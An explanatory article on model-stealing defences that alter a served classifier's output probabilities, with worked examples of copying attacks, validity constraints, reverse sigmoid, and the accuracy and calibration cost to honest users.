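# Altering a Served Model's Output Probabilities to Prevent Model Stealing, and the Accuracy It Costs

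## How a copy is trained from the probabilities a model serves

Model stealing, or model extraction, means training a copy of someone else's machine-learning model on the answers that model returns to queries. The company that owns the original (the provider) keeps the model's parameters and training data private and sells its predictions, often at a price per query. A served model is one that customers can query but not download. Most customers are honest users, who use the answers without training a model on them. A copier is a customer who queries the served model to train a copy. Papers call the copy a substitute, a knockoff, a student, a clone or a stolen model. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023), a survey of more than 100 papers, lists a dozen such names.

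In that survey, the two most prominent kinds of defence are monitoring queries and altering the model's outputs. Commercial services usually return a probability for every class along with the predicted class. A copier trains on those probabilities, so a provider can try to spoil the training by altering them. Honest users also receive the altered probabilities, so research on these defences is largely about how much a provider can damage the copy while doing little harm to those users.

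Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, describe customers who copy a model to avoid paying for queries, to extract private facts about its training data, or to learn how to evade a spam or fraud filter. Copying an image classifier also saves the work of collecting images and the expense of paying experts to label them. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Knockoff Nets*, used $30 worth of queries to make a usable copy of a commercial face-analysis service. The copy reached 76 to 82% of the service's accuracy.

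### From scores to probabilities

A classifier with K classes ends in K raw scores, called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities: it raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all K results. Suppose a model that sorts photographs into cat, fox and dog computes the logits 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 for some picture. The exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, their sum is 11.21, and the probabilities come out as

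y = (0.66, 0.24, 0.10).

The vector y is the clean vector, the one the model actually computed. Its highest entry gives the top label, here "cat".

A customer who sees only the word "cat" learns one thing about the picture. The full vector also shows that the served model finds the picture more fox-like than dog-like, and by how much. Training a model on such graded answers is an established technique called distillation, in which a developer passes the knowledge of a large "teacher" network to a small "student". The developer has advantages that a copier lacks. As Orekondy and colleagues point out, the student in distillation usually learns from the true labels as well, and from teacher probabilities that the developer has flattened by dividing the logits by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. The copier has no true labels and receives finished probabilities at temperature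 1. (The second handicap is slight where the service returns many decimals, since the logarithms of the probabilities equal the logits up to a constant.)

### The copying procedure

The copier chooses inputs, such as images for an image classifier, sends each one to the served model, and stores it with the vector of probabilities that the model returns. These pairs, called a transfer set, take the place of the labelled data that the provider had to pay for.

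Next the copier picks an architecture for the copy. The copier cannot see the original's architecture, but the copy does not need to match it. Orekondy and colleagues found that a ResNet-34 (a common image network) copied a VGG-16 (an older, bulkier one) about as well as it copied another ResNet-34, and that larger copies tended to do better. The copier usually starts with a network already trained on ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs, and trains it to reproduce the stored vectors.

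The training minimises cross-entropy. If the copy with parameters w assigns probability fₖ(x; w) to class k on input x, its loss on that input is

L = − Σₖ yₖ log fₖ(x; w).

If the untrained copy outputs (0.20, 0.50, 0.30) for the cat picture, its loss is 1.35. The lowest possible loss is 0.85, the entropy of y, which the copy reaches only when its vector equals y. Minimising cross-entropy is therefore the same as minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

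Researchers then test the copy on the served model's own test set, which contains pictures that neither model trained on, and compare the two accuracies. Some papers also report fidelity, the share of inputs on which the copy and the original give the same answer, whether right or wrong. A real copier seldom has the provider's test set, so Orekondy and colleagues had to build substitutes for the $30 experiment by querying the service on about 5,000 images per image source and screening its answers by hand.

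### How one answer moves the copy

Training proceeds in small steps. At each step the copier computes the direction in which a change of parameters would lower the loss fastest, and moves the parameters a little way along it. That direction is the negative gradient of the loss. The served vector y does not depend on the copy's parameters, so it passes through the differentiation untouched:

−∇L = Σₖ yₖ ∇ log fₖ(x; w) = Gᵀy.

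G is a matrix with one row per class. Row k is the gradient of the copy's log-probability for class k on this input, which is the direction to change the copy's parameters to make it more confident of class k. Each row has one entry per parameter of the copy, over 100 million for a VGG-16. Gᵀy is the sum of the rows, each weighted by the probability the provider served for its class.

In *Prediction Poisoning*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2020) used this identity to build the first defence aimed at the copy's training. The provider doesn't control G, which depends on the copier's model, but it can return an altered vector ỹ in place of y. The copy's training update then follows Gᵀỹ, and the error in that update is exactly Gᵀ(ỹ − y).

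If the copy's three logits are its only parameters in the three-class example, the row for cat is (0.80, −0.50, −0.30), which raises the cat logit and lowers the others. The row for fox is (−0.20, 0.50, −0.30) and the row for dog is (−0.20, −0.50, 0.70). Weighting the rows by 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10 gives an update of (0.46, −0.26, −0.20), which is the served vector minus the copy's current one. If the provider shifts 0.20 of probability from cat to dog, it returns (0.46, 0.24, 0.30). The top label is still "cat", so a customer who wanted only the label is unaffected. The update, however, becomes (0.26, −0.26, 0.00). It raises the cat logit more slowly and leaves the dog logit unchanged, even though the copy assigns dog a probability of 0.30 and the served model's unaltered probability is 0.10.

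In a real network the classes share parameters, so shifting probability between two classes also changes how the copy treats all the others, and the provider can look for the shift that disrupts this most. But because probabilities are non-negative and sum to 1, the provider can only choose among weighted averages of the K rows and cannot push the copy in an arbitrary direction. To misdirect the copy deliberately, the provider must also estimate G, which depends on the copy's current parameters. The provider never sees these parameters, and they change at every step.

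The identity holds for one example and a cross-entropy loss. In practice, copiers average the updates from many examples and use optimisers that blend in earlier steps. The served probabilities are still the weights, but errors on different examples can cancel. A copier can also discard part of the answer by training on the top label alone. This is equivalent to replacing y with (1, 0, 0), so the update is only the cat row.

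### Choosing what to ask

Copiers of image classifiers have mostly drawn their queries from one of two sources. Knockoff Nets, the 2018 paper's method, uses ordinary photographs from a large public collection without trying to match the provider's data. In its simplest form, the copier samples them at random. Most of the photographs are unrelated to the task, but the served model still returns probabilities for them. A bird species classifier, for example, returns a distribution over bird species for a photograph of a gym. Although each such output looks meaningless, a copy trained on many of them performs well. In the 2018 experiments, a copy of a 200-species bird classifier trained on 60,000 random ImageNet photographs scored 68.0% on the birds, against 76.5% for the original, even though fewer than a tenth of the species appeared in the query photographs.

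A more elaborate version learns which categories of photograph to sample. It favours pictures that the served model classifies with high confidence, for which its predictions vary, and for which the copy's predictions still differ from its own. With ImageNet as the source, this raised the bird copy's accuracy to 69.7% but lowered that of the copy of a diabetic eye disease classifier from 47.7% to 44.6%. For *Prediction Poisoning*, Orekondy and colleagues used only the random version, because the learned one had helped only marginally when the query pictures came from a source unrelated to the provider's data.

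Jacobian augmentation suits a copier who has a few pictures of the right kind. Papernot and colleagues devised it to build a copy that would help them find inputs that fool a served model. The copier queries the served model on a small seed set (between 100 and 1,000 images in the tests of Orekondy and colleagues) and trains a first copy on the answers. The copier then makes a variant of each image by nudging every pixel up or down by a small fixed amount, according to the sign of the copy's gradient with respect to that pixel. The copier queries the served model on these variants, retrains the copy on the enlarged set, and repeats the cycle, with up to twice as many images each time. The variants help trace the boundaries between the served model's classes, but they add little variety because they all descend from the same few pictures.

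*Prediction Poisoning* compared both sources on undefended models with 50,000 queries each. The table gives test accuracy in percent, using the best of three variants for Jacobian augmentation.

| Served model's task | Classes | Served model | Copy, Jacobian augmentation | Copy, Knockoff Nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10 | 99.4 | 89.4 | 99.1 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 10 | 92.0 | 68.7 | 69.2 |
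| CIFAR10 (small photographs) | 10 | 92.0 | 73.8 | 78.7 |
| CIFAR100 (small photographs) | 100 | 72.2 | 39.2 | 51.9 |
| CUB200 (bird species) | 200 | 80.4 | 21.5 | 65.1 |
| Caltech256 (everyday objects) | 256 | 80.0 | 29.5 | 74.6 |

The gap is much wider on the tasks with many classes, which is consistent with the conclusion of *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) that Jacobian methods succeed only on small datasets. *D-ADD* (2025) attributes this weakness to the methods being designed to approximate decision boundaries, which does not necessarily produce an accurate classifier.

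The Caltech256 result, 74.6% against 80.0%, is a useful benchmark for what a defence has to prevent. At Google's minimum 2016 price of 50 cents per thousand queries, the 50,000 answers would have cost $25. But the copier also had help from outside the served model. Its VGG-16 started from public pretrained weights, and its queries came from ImageNet, whose categories cover 42% of the Caltech256 classes by the 2018 paper's count. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), an independent study of Knockoff Nets, lists a public pretrained network among the attack's assumptions, along with a service that always returns the complete probability vector. A later survey, *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021), reports that in that study, copying between different architectures worked well provided both models were pretrained. The experiments therefore measure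 copying by someone who already has a good public starting point, which is realistic for photographs but less obviously so for specialised data such as medical scans.

Newer methods do without a picture collection and train a generator network to produce the queries. According to *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks*, two of them, MAZE and DFME, need millions of queries, while Knockoff Nets needs thousands. The older approach is still in use. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) uses Knockoff Nets and plain training on returned probabilities as its two attacks. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) documents that copying has spread well beyond images, including to language models.

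### What the provider can see

In the usual threat model, the copier does not know the served model's architecture, parameters or training data. In *Knockoff Nets*, the copier also does not know what the classes mean. *Prediction Poisoning* assumes a provider that cannot tell whether a query comes from a copier or an honest user and does not know how the copier chooses its queries. Such a provider alters each answer independently of earlier ones, so a copier gains nothing by spreading queries over many accounts.

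The defence affects honest users because the provider cannot reliably tell their queries from a copier's. A copier using Knockoff Nets sends ordinary photographs that an honest user might also send. Some detectors look for successive queries that are unusually close together, a pattern typical of Jacobian augmentation but not of random photographs. The provider can therefore alter every answer, including those to honest users, or guess which queries are suspicious and accept that some guesses will be wrong.

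Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2016 that an attacker can fully recover a simple model from high-precision probabilities. In a logistic regression with d input features, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the returned probability, is a linear function of the input with d + 1 unknown parameters, so d + 1 queries give enough equations to solve for all of them. They trained a digit classifier in their own account on Amazon's service and extracted it with 650 queries in 70 seconds. The copy matched the original on every input they tested. The first countermeasures were crude. Returning only the label forced their attacks to use up to 100 times as many queries but did not stop them. They also proposed rounding the probabilities.

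Solving equations does not carry over to large image networks. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) tried the 2016 approach on their classifiers in the conference version of *Knockoff Nets*, and the copies did no better than chance. Against networks of that size, copiers instead train a copy on the served model's answers, and it can learn from answers that are only roughly right.

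## What an altered probability vector must satisfy, and what honest users can lose

A provider that alters its model's probabilities must still return a vector that customers' software will accept as probabilities. For a classifier with K classes, the K entries of the altered vector ỹ must be nonnegative and sum to 1. The set of all such vectors is the probability simplex. With three classes, it is a triangle whose corners, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), each assign probability 1 to a single class.

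Any further condition is the provider's choice, made for the sake of honest users. The provider can require the altered vector to keep the top label of the clean vector y, or to keep the ranking of all the classes, which is stricter. For example, (0.60, 0.10, 0.30) has the same top label as (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) but swaps second and third place. The provider can also hold the L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute changes to all the entries, within a budget ε:

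‖ỹ − y‖₁ = Σₖ |ỹₖ − yₖ| ≤ ε.

*ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) imposes both validity conditions, so an altered vector must keep the same top label and stay within the budget. The paper notes that the L1 distance between two probability vectors can't exceed 2. Each vector's probabilities sum to 1, so an alteration can remove at most 1 in total from some classes and must add the same amount to others.

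Other defences impose fewer conditions. Lee, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations*, require that the entries sum to 1, that the provider can control the size of the change, and that the top label stays the same. Orekondy and colleagues set a budget for the size of the change and make preserving the top label optional. Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022), in *How to Steer Your Adversary*, set only a budget. Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, call a defence accuracy-preserving if it never changes the top label and accuracy-constrained if it only limits the drop in accuracy.

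### Keeping the vector valid

Adding noise directly to the probabilities usually breaks the validity conditions. For example, a provider might add (−0.60, 0, −0.15), a change of L1 size 0.75, to the clean vector (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) for cat, fox and dog. The result, (0.10, 0.20, −0.05), has a negative entry and sums to 0.25 instead of 1.

The quickest repair is to clip and renormalise, which means setting negative entries to zero and dividing the rest by their sum. Clipping gives (0.10, 0.20, 0), and dividing by 0.30 gives (0.33, 0.67, 0). This vector is valid, but it lies 0.93 from the clean one. A provider who had sized the noise to fit a budget of 0.75 has exceeded it, because dividing by a sum far below 1 magnifies the remaining entries.

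Alternatively, the provider can project the broken vector onto the simplex, which means returning the valid vector closest to it in straight-line distance. Projection shifts every entry by the same constant and sets any remaining negative entries to zero, using the constant that makes the total 1. Here every entry rises by 0.25, giving (0.35, 0.45, 0.20), which is 0.70 from the clean vector and within the budget, but projection does not guarantee this. If the noise is (−0.30, 0, 0), projection returns (0.50, 0.30, 0.20), a change of 0.40 from noise of size 0.30, while renormalising returns (0.57, 0.29, 0.14), a change of 0.26. Either repair can break the budget, so the provider has to measure the distance after the repair. Neither repair reverses the order of any two entries, so the noise caused the top label to change from cat to fox in the first example.

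Interpolation needs no repair. The provider picks a second valid vector y* and returns a blend,

ỹ = (1 − α)y + αy*, with α between 0 and 1.

A weighted average of two valid vectors is valid, and its L1 distance from y is α times the distance between y and y*. The provider therefore meets the budget by setting α to the smaller of 1 and ε/‖y* − y‖₁. Suppose y* is the certain answer "fox", (0, 1, 0), which is 1.60 away from y. A budget of 0.4 gives α = 0.25 and the vector (0.525, 0.400, 0.075), in which cat is still the top label. A budget of 0.6 gives α = 0.375 and roughly (0.44, 0.50, 0.06), in which fox is the top label. Interpolation can therefore change the top label unless y and y* share it. Orekondy and colleagues construct their altered vectors by interpolation. It also works as a last step after any other method, since the provider can blend a vector that exceeds the budget back towards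 the clean vector until it fits.

The fourth way is to add noise to the logits and apply softmax again, which always returns a valid probability vector. Adding (−0.5, +0.5, 0) to the logits behind (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) produces (0.497, 0.386, 0.117), an L1 change of 0.41. Doubling the noise produces (0.286, 0.603, 0.111), a change of 0.83, and makes fox the top label. The method therefore doesn't guarantee that the change stays within the budget or that the top label stays the same. The effect of the noise also depends on the original vector. The same (−0.5, +0.5, 0) changes a confident vector, (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), by only 0.05, so a provider who wants a fixed budget has to check each answer.

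Every condition so far, including the budget, can be written as linear equations and inequalities, so a provider can search directly among permitted vectors instead of altering a vector and repairing it afterwards. Mazeika et al. and Tang et al. both set up the search for the most damaging permitted vector as a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem for which fast exact methods exist.

### How much accuracy a budget can cost

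A budget on the L1 distance between the clean and altered vectors limits the loss of accuracy, even if the provider doesn't promise to preserve the top label. Both vectors sum to 1, so the total increase equals the total decrease, and if the L1 distance is at most ε, each total is at most ε/2. At worst, the leading class loses ε/2 and its closest rival gains ε/2, which narrows the gap between them by ε.

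The margin is the gap between the two highest probabilities. If the margin is larger than ε, no alteration within the budget can change the top label. For example, the vector (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) has a margin of 0.50. With ε = 0.4, the provider can move at most 0.20 from cat to fox, which gives (0.50, 0.40, 0.10) and leaves cat as the top label. With ε = 0.6, it can move 0.30 and return (0.40, 0.50, 0.10), which changes the top label to fox. At ε = 0.5, the two classes can tie at 0.45.

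Accuracy can only fall when a correct label flips, so

accuracy lost ≤ share of test inputs that the served model classifies correctly with margin ≤ ε.

Suppose a model gets 920 of 1,000 test images right, and 50 of those 920 have margins of 0.4 or less. With a budget of 0.4, no defence can lower its accuracy below 87%. The provider can compute this floor for every ε in one pass over its own test set, before choosing a defence. The guarantee holds for inputs like those in the test set. If a customer sends harder inputs, more of them will have small margins and the floor will be lower.

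The bound also helps explain why Orekondy and colleagues found that budgets between 0.95 and 0.99, about half the maximum of 2, kept the accuracy of their served CIFAR10 classifier within 10% of the original. An image classifier often assigns nearly all its probability to one class, which puts the margin close to 1, so almost no label can flip until ε is also close to 1.

Actual losses are usually smaller than the bound. A provider trying to mislead a copy may have no reason to change the top label. With ε = 0.6, it might prefer to add 0.30 to dog, taking 0.20 from fox and 0.10 from cat, and return (0.60, 0, 0.40). This uses the whole budget without changing the top label. An alteration also sometimes turns a wrong answer into the right one. *Caliber* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about random noise on logits and therefore separates accuracy from agreement, the share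 of inputs on which the altered and clean answers have the same top label.

A defence can change many of a model's labels while barely lowering its accuracy. Lee and colleagues tested reverse sigmoid, a defence that alters the probabilities but is meant to preserve the top label, on a CIFAR-10 classifier. The label changed on about 15% of inputs, yet accuracy fell only from 75% to 73%. Most of the changes must have replaced one wrong label with another, or been offset by corrections elsewhere. A user who looks only at the error rate would hardly notice, but the change is large for a user who has tuned other software around the model's particular mistakes.

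The top label also flips more often on inputs where the model was least confident. When Wang and colleagues set their noise so that the served model kept 75% of its clean accuracy, the top label flipped on 42.6% of all CIFAR-100 inputs, but on 72.8% of the fifth of inputs with the smallest margins. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions for language models, the figures were 39.1% and 59.8%. The average loss of accuracy therefore understates the harm to a user who works mostly with borderline cases.

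A provider that wants no flips can limit the change to each answer to slightly less than that answer's margin. The drawback is that it must return borderline answers, whose margins are small, almost unaltered.

### What unchanged accuracy leaves out

Accuracy depends only on which label ranks first, so a provider can badly distort the probabilities without changing accuracy. The simplest way is to divide the logits by a higher temperature T before softmax, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and renormalises. Probabilities of (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) for cat, fox and dog become (0.52, 0.28, 0.20) at T = 2 and (0.37, 0.33, 0.30) at T = 10, and they approach (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) as T grows. The ranking stays the same at every finite temperature, but a customer who receives (0.37, 0.33, 0.30) can't tell whether the original probabilities clearly favoured cat or were nearly equal.

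Mazeika and colleagues raise this objection to comparing defences by accuracy alone. They note that a defence can score well by raising the temperature, which leaves classification error unchanged but destroys information. (In principle, anyone who knows the temperature T and receives enough decimals can reverse the change. A copier could do this as easily as an honest user, so raising the temperature alone is a weak defence as well as a harmful one.) To address the problem, Mazeika and colleagues excluded any result whose average L1 distance exceeded 1.0, a threshold they call conservatively large. This removed every reverse sigmoid result from the part of their comparison that held the loss of accuracy fixed.

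An L1 cutoff of 1.0 works for confident classifiers with many classes. Flattening a ten-class vector whose top entry is 0.99 changes it by about 1.78. Flattening (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) completely changes it by only 0.73, which falls below the cutoff. Whether an L1 distance is large therefore depends on how confident the clean vector was.

Returning only the top label, without probabilities, is an even plainer case. *Improving Robustness to Model Inversion Attacks via Mutual Information Regularization* (2020) addresses a related problem, in which an attacker uses a model's answers to reconstruct private training data. It calls the label-only answer a trivial defence that scores well on test accuracy but leaves out useful confidence information. Returning only the label changes (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) to (1, 0, 0), a change of 0.60. Orekondy and colleagues put the change at about 1, give or take 0.5,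 on their harder image tasks.

Some providers nevertheless withhold most of their models' output probabilities. Mazeika and colleagues reported in 2022 that the OpenAI API and AI21 Studio, two services selling access to language models, returned about 2% and 0.03% of the available probabilities, respectively. They present altering the probabilities as a way for providers to reveal more of them. On that view, to judge fairly what honest users lose, we should compare an altered vector with a truncated one, since the provider may never have offered the complete, unaltered vector.

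### Measures of the damage

Researchers use several measures of what an alteration does to the rest of the vector. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the altered vector from the clean one is

KL(y ‖ ỹ) = Σₖ yₖ ln(yₖ/ỹₖ),

in units called nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero only if the vectors are identical. It depends on ratios, where the L1 distance depends on differences, so it punishes a provider severely for returning a probability near zero for a class that the clean model considered possible. The table applies both measures to five alterations of (0.70, 0.20, 0.10).

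| Returned vector | How the provider obtained it | Top label | L1 distance | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.50, 0.40, 0.10) | Moved 0.20 from cat to fox | Cat | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| (0.40, 0.50, 0.10) | Moved 0.30 from cat to fox | Fox | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| (0.60, 0, 0.40) | Moved 0.30 to dog from the others | Cat | 0.60 | Infinite |
| (1, 0, 0) | Returned the label alone | Cat | 0.60 | Infinite |
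| (0.37, 0.33, 0.30) | Raised the temperature to 10 | Cat | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Three quite different altered vectors are each at an L1 distance of 0.60 from the original. The one with the wrong label has the lowest KL divergence, but a user who needs only labels would prefer either of the others.

Both measures compare the altered vector with the clean one, whereas log loss compares it with the truth. For one input, log loss is −ln ỹ_c, where c is the correct class, and researchers average it over a test set. If the picture is a cat, the clean vector scores 0.36 and (0.50, 0.40, 0.10) scores 0.69. If it is a fox, the scores are 1.61 and 0.92, so the altered vector has the lower loss. Over many pictures for which the clean probabilities are accurate (70% cats, 20% foxes, 10% dogs), the average log loss rises from 0.80 to 0.90. For any altered vector, the increase equals the KL divergence as long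 as the clean probabilities are accurate.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the answers turn out to be correct. Among all the answers to which a well-calibrated model gives 0.90, nine in ten are right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. One sorts the test inputs into bins by the probability of their top label, and in each bin takes the difference between the average stated probability and the share of correct answers:

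ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/n) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|,

where nₘ of the n test inputs fall in bin m. A model can have perfect accuracy and terrible calibration. If it is always right and always reports 0.40, its calibration error is 0.60.

Lee and colleagues provide the clearest example of a defense that preserves accuracy while making the probabilities less informative. With reverse sigmoid in place, their MNIST digit classifier kept its 99% accuracy, but the KL divergence between altered and clean outputs averaged 3.27 nats. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, was 0.41. For comparison, a flat ten-class vector has a cosine similarity of 0.32 with a fully certain one. Since a good digit classifier is nearly certain most of the time, honest users were receiving the right digit with probabilities that had lost much of their meaning.

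An entropy measurement by Orekondy and colleagues supports this reading. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and its maximum for ten classes is 3.32 bits. They compared reverse sigmoid with the label-keeping version of their own defence on MNIST, with the same labels and the same average L1 distance of 1.0. Reverse sigmoid's vectors had a mean entropy of 3.02 bits, close to uniform, while their own defence's had 1.79 bits, so customers would receive very different vectors from the two.

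### When a user acts on the probabilities

Suppose a company uses a served model to sort scanned letters. It files a letter automatically if the top probability is above 0.80 and sends it to a clerk otherwise. For each letter in a batch of 1,000, the model computes (0.90, 0.06, 0.04). If the company receives these probabilities unaltered, it files all 1,000 letters automatically and accepts about 100 mistakes, since the model is well calibrated.

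Now suppose the provider returns (0.70, 0.16, 0.14). The L1 distance of 0.40 is smaller than the original margin of 0.84, so the label stays the same and accuracy does not change. But no letter passes the threshold, so the clerk has to read all 1,000. Within this batch, the calibration error rises from 0 to 0.20, and the average log loss from 0.39 to 0.51.

If the provider lowered the probability of every confident answer by the same amount, the company could lower its threshold to match and lose nothing. The company can't do this when the defence chooses each alteration separately. Under the same budget, such a defence could also return 0.82 for a letter whose clean probability was 0.62. The company would then file that letter automatically, with a 38% chance of error, while sending the safer letters to the clerk.

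If the budget holds for every answer and the provider publishes it, the company can adjust its threshold to allow for the alteration. No single entry can move by more than ε/2, so under a budget of 0.1, a served probability of 0.85 guarantees a clean probability of at least 0.80. The company can raise its threshold to 0.85 and be as safe as before, though the clerk will have more work. With a budget of 0.4, the safe threshold would be 1.00, and automation would practically stop. This example illustrates the claim by Mazeika and colleagues that users can get substantial value from a guarantee that the altered vector is close to the clean one. However, the L1 distances in their tables are averages over the copier's queries. An honest user can infer little about any particular answer from an average, and the copier's pictures may not resemble the user's own.

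Abstaining works like the threshold in that the user discards the least confident answers, so it depends on the order of confidence across inputs. When the letters with confidences of 0.90 and 0.62 are served at 0.70 and 0.82, that order reverses, and the user would discard the better answer. This can happen even if each vector keeps its ranking of classes.

An alteration that is accuracy-preserving for the served model can also change the decisions of customers who combine its output with another model's. Suppose a customer averages the served model's (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) with a second model's (0.30, 0.60, 0.10). The average is (0.50, 0.40, 0.10), so the combined answer is cat. If the provider instead returns (0.50, 0.40, 0.10), its top label is still cat, but the average becomes (0.40, 0.50, 0.10) and the combined answer becomes fox.

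Papers on these defences acknowledge such uses in general terms. Tang and colleagues cite detecting inputs unlike the training data as a task that needs the scores, and adopt the L1 distance as a generic measure because usefulness differs from task to task. Wang and colleagues observe that a customer who reads only labels notices nothing until a label flips, while one who uses the full vector receives changed values at much milder settings. Lee and colleagues expect larger changes when the model is confident, but think these are unlikely to affect the decision in many applications. That is reasonable if the decision is the top label, but the letter-sorting company decides by threshold and relies on the confident answers.

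There is little direct evidence of how much such users lose in practice. Lee and colleagues measured agreement, cosine similarity, absolute error and KL divergence. Orekondy and colleagues, and later Mazeika and colleagues, judged usefulness mainly by accuracy and L1 distance. None of the three papers reports the calibration error of the altered probabilities or tests them in a task with a threshold, abstention or a second model. *Caliber* uses the word "calibration" throughout, but to mean choosing the noise level that brings accuracy to a chosen target. The 2020 paper on model inversion, by contrast, includes expected calibration error in its account of how much a defence degrades the model, and counts one defence as better than another only if it gives more protection at the same model performance.

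*Model Privacy* (2025) proposes a similar rule for model stealing. It defines utility loss as the average, over an honest user's queries, of a loss function that reflects what that user needs, and it compares defences only at equal utility loss. For a user who needs labels, the function would count label disagreements, and for one who needs probabilities, it might be the L1 distance or the KL divergence. Because the loss function depends on the user, altered vectors that are useless to one customer can be harmless to another.

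Like the L1 distance and the KL divergence, however, it is measured from the clean answer. If the served model is overconfident, moving away from that answer can improve calibration. If only 700 of the 1,000 letters had been labelled correctly, the clean 0.90 would have been too high by 0.20 and the altered 0.70 exactly right. So a large distance from the clean vector doesn't by itself show that calibration got worse. Researchers have to check the altered probabilities against true labels to find out.

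## Alterations that keep the top label

A provider can alter a probability vector without changing its top label, which is the part most customers read. The oldest methods remove detail by rounding the probabilities or leaving some of them out. Reverse sigmoid, which Lee and colleagues proposed in 2018, returns a full vector with misleading values. All of these methods still reveal the top label, so a copier can train on it and ignore the rest.

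### Rounding, top-k answers and labels alone

For the cat picture with logits 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, the model computes the probabilities (0.659, 0.242, 0.099). Rounding them to two decimals changes the vector by an L1 distance of 0.005, and rounding to one decimal, which gives (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), changes it by 0.08. Rounded probabilities may not sum to 1. For example, three classes at one third each become 0.33, 0.33 and 0.33. Rounding can also create a tie for the top label, as when 0.504 and 0.496 both become 0.50. The provider can renormalise so that the probabilities sum to 1, and can report the top label separately in case of a tie.

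Rounding removes more information from the output of a model with many classes. At two decimals, every probability below 0.005 becomes zero. If a 200-species bird classifier gives 100 species a probability of 0.004 each, rounding deletes a total probability of 0.40.

In 2016, the machine-learning service BigML reported probabilities to five decimals, and Amazon reported them to 16 significant digits. Tramèr and colleagues repeated their equation-solving attack with rounded probabilities on softmax regression models (the many-class form of logistic regression). Rounding to four or five decimals made no difference, while rounding to two or three made the recovered models less accurate, though still far more accurate than copies trained on labels alone. Rounding did more damage to their decision-tree attack, which used the confidence score to recognise which leaf a query had reached. On most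 of the classification trees, rounding to three or four decimals severely weakened that attack because different leaves began to share a score.

If rounding moves each probability by a few thousandths, the training update Gᵀỹ for a copy of an image network changes by a correspondingly small amount. Unlike copying a decision tree, copying an image network doesn't involve telling leaves apart.

Another option is to return the k most probable classes and drop the rest, much as some language-model services return only the likeliest tokens. Suppose the k highest probabilities sum to S, and the provider rescales them to sum to 1. The dropped classes lose 1 − S in total and the kept classes gain the same amount, so

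‖ỹ − y‖₁ = 2(1 − S).

Truncating the probabilities (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) to the top two classes and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives (0.78, 0.22, 0), an L1 distance of 0.20 from the original. Orekondy and colleagues named truncation as the provider's likely countermeasure when they introduced Knockoff Nets.

With k = 1, the provider returns the label alone, which amounts to giving the top class a probability of 1. S is then the highest clean probability, p, so the distance is

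‖ỹ − y‖₁ = 2(1 − p).

If the model gives its top label probability p, returning only that label changes the output by an L1 distance of 2(1 − p). The distance is 0.02 when p is 0.99 and 1.40 when p is 0.30, so withholding the probabilities alters a confident answer much less than a doubtful one. Orekondy and colleagues reported an average distance of about 1 for label-only answers on their harder tasks, which corresponds to an average top probability of about 0.5. Under a budget of 0.4, a provider could return the bare label only when its probability was at least 0.80.

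### How reverse sigmoid alters a vector

Lee and colleagues wanted customers to go on receiving a complete vector. They asked which alteration would cause the highest loss for a copy that already matched the served model exactly. The answer was to push the top class down and the least probable classes up, as far as the limits allow. An alteration that extreme would return nearly the same values for every input, so Lee and colleagues softened it into a curve:

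ỹⱼ = α(yⱼ − β(s(γ s⁻¹(yⱼ)) − ½)).

Here s(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and s⁻¹(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)) is its inverse. The provider chooses β, the strength of the alteration, and γ, which shapes the curve. The normaliser α rescales the entries so that they sum to 1. The formula subtracts a term that is positive for probabilities above ½ and negative for those below, so high probabilities fall and low ones rise before rescaling.

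The table works through (0.90, 0.099, 0.001) with β = 0.7 and γ = 0.2.

| Class | Clean probability | Amount subtracted | Result | Returned probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.900 | 0.076 | 0.824 | 0.68 |
| Fox | 0.099 | −0.076 | 0.175 | 0.14 |
| Dog | 0.001 | −0.209 | 0.210 | 0.17 |

The results sum to 1.21, so α is 0.83. The top label is still cat, and the L1 distance is 0.44. But dog, which originally had a probability near zero, now ranks above fox, so an honest user who looks at the second guess gets the wrong label.

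The reversal depends on γ. If γ were 1, the sigmoid and its inverse would cancel, leaving α((1 − β)yⱼ + β/2). That flattens the vector but keeps its order, and anyone who knew β could undo it. When γ is well below 1, the boost grows very steeply as a probability approaches zero. It can grow faster than the probability shrinks, which gives the less likely class the higher output.

Because of the same bend, two different clean probabilities can produce the same result. With the settings above, 0.001 and 0.15 both become 0.21 before rescaling. To three decimals, (0.849, 0.150, 0.001) and (0.849, 0.001, 0.150) both come back as (0.652, 0.174, 0.174), so nobody can tell from the answer whether the model ranked fox or dog higher. With K classes, up to 2ᴷ clean vectors could produce the same answer, though a network trained to reverse the alteration can recover part of the hidden information.

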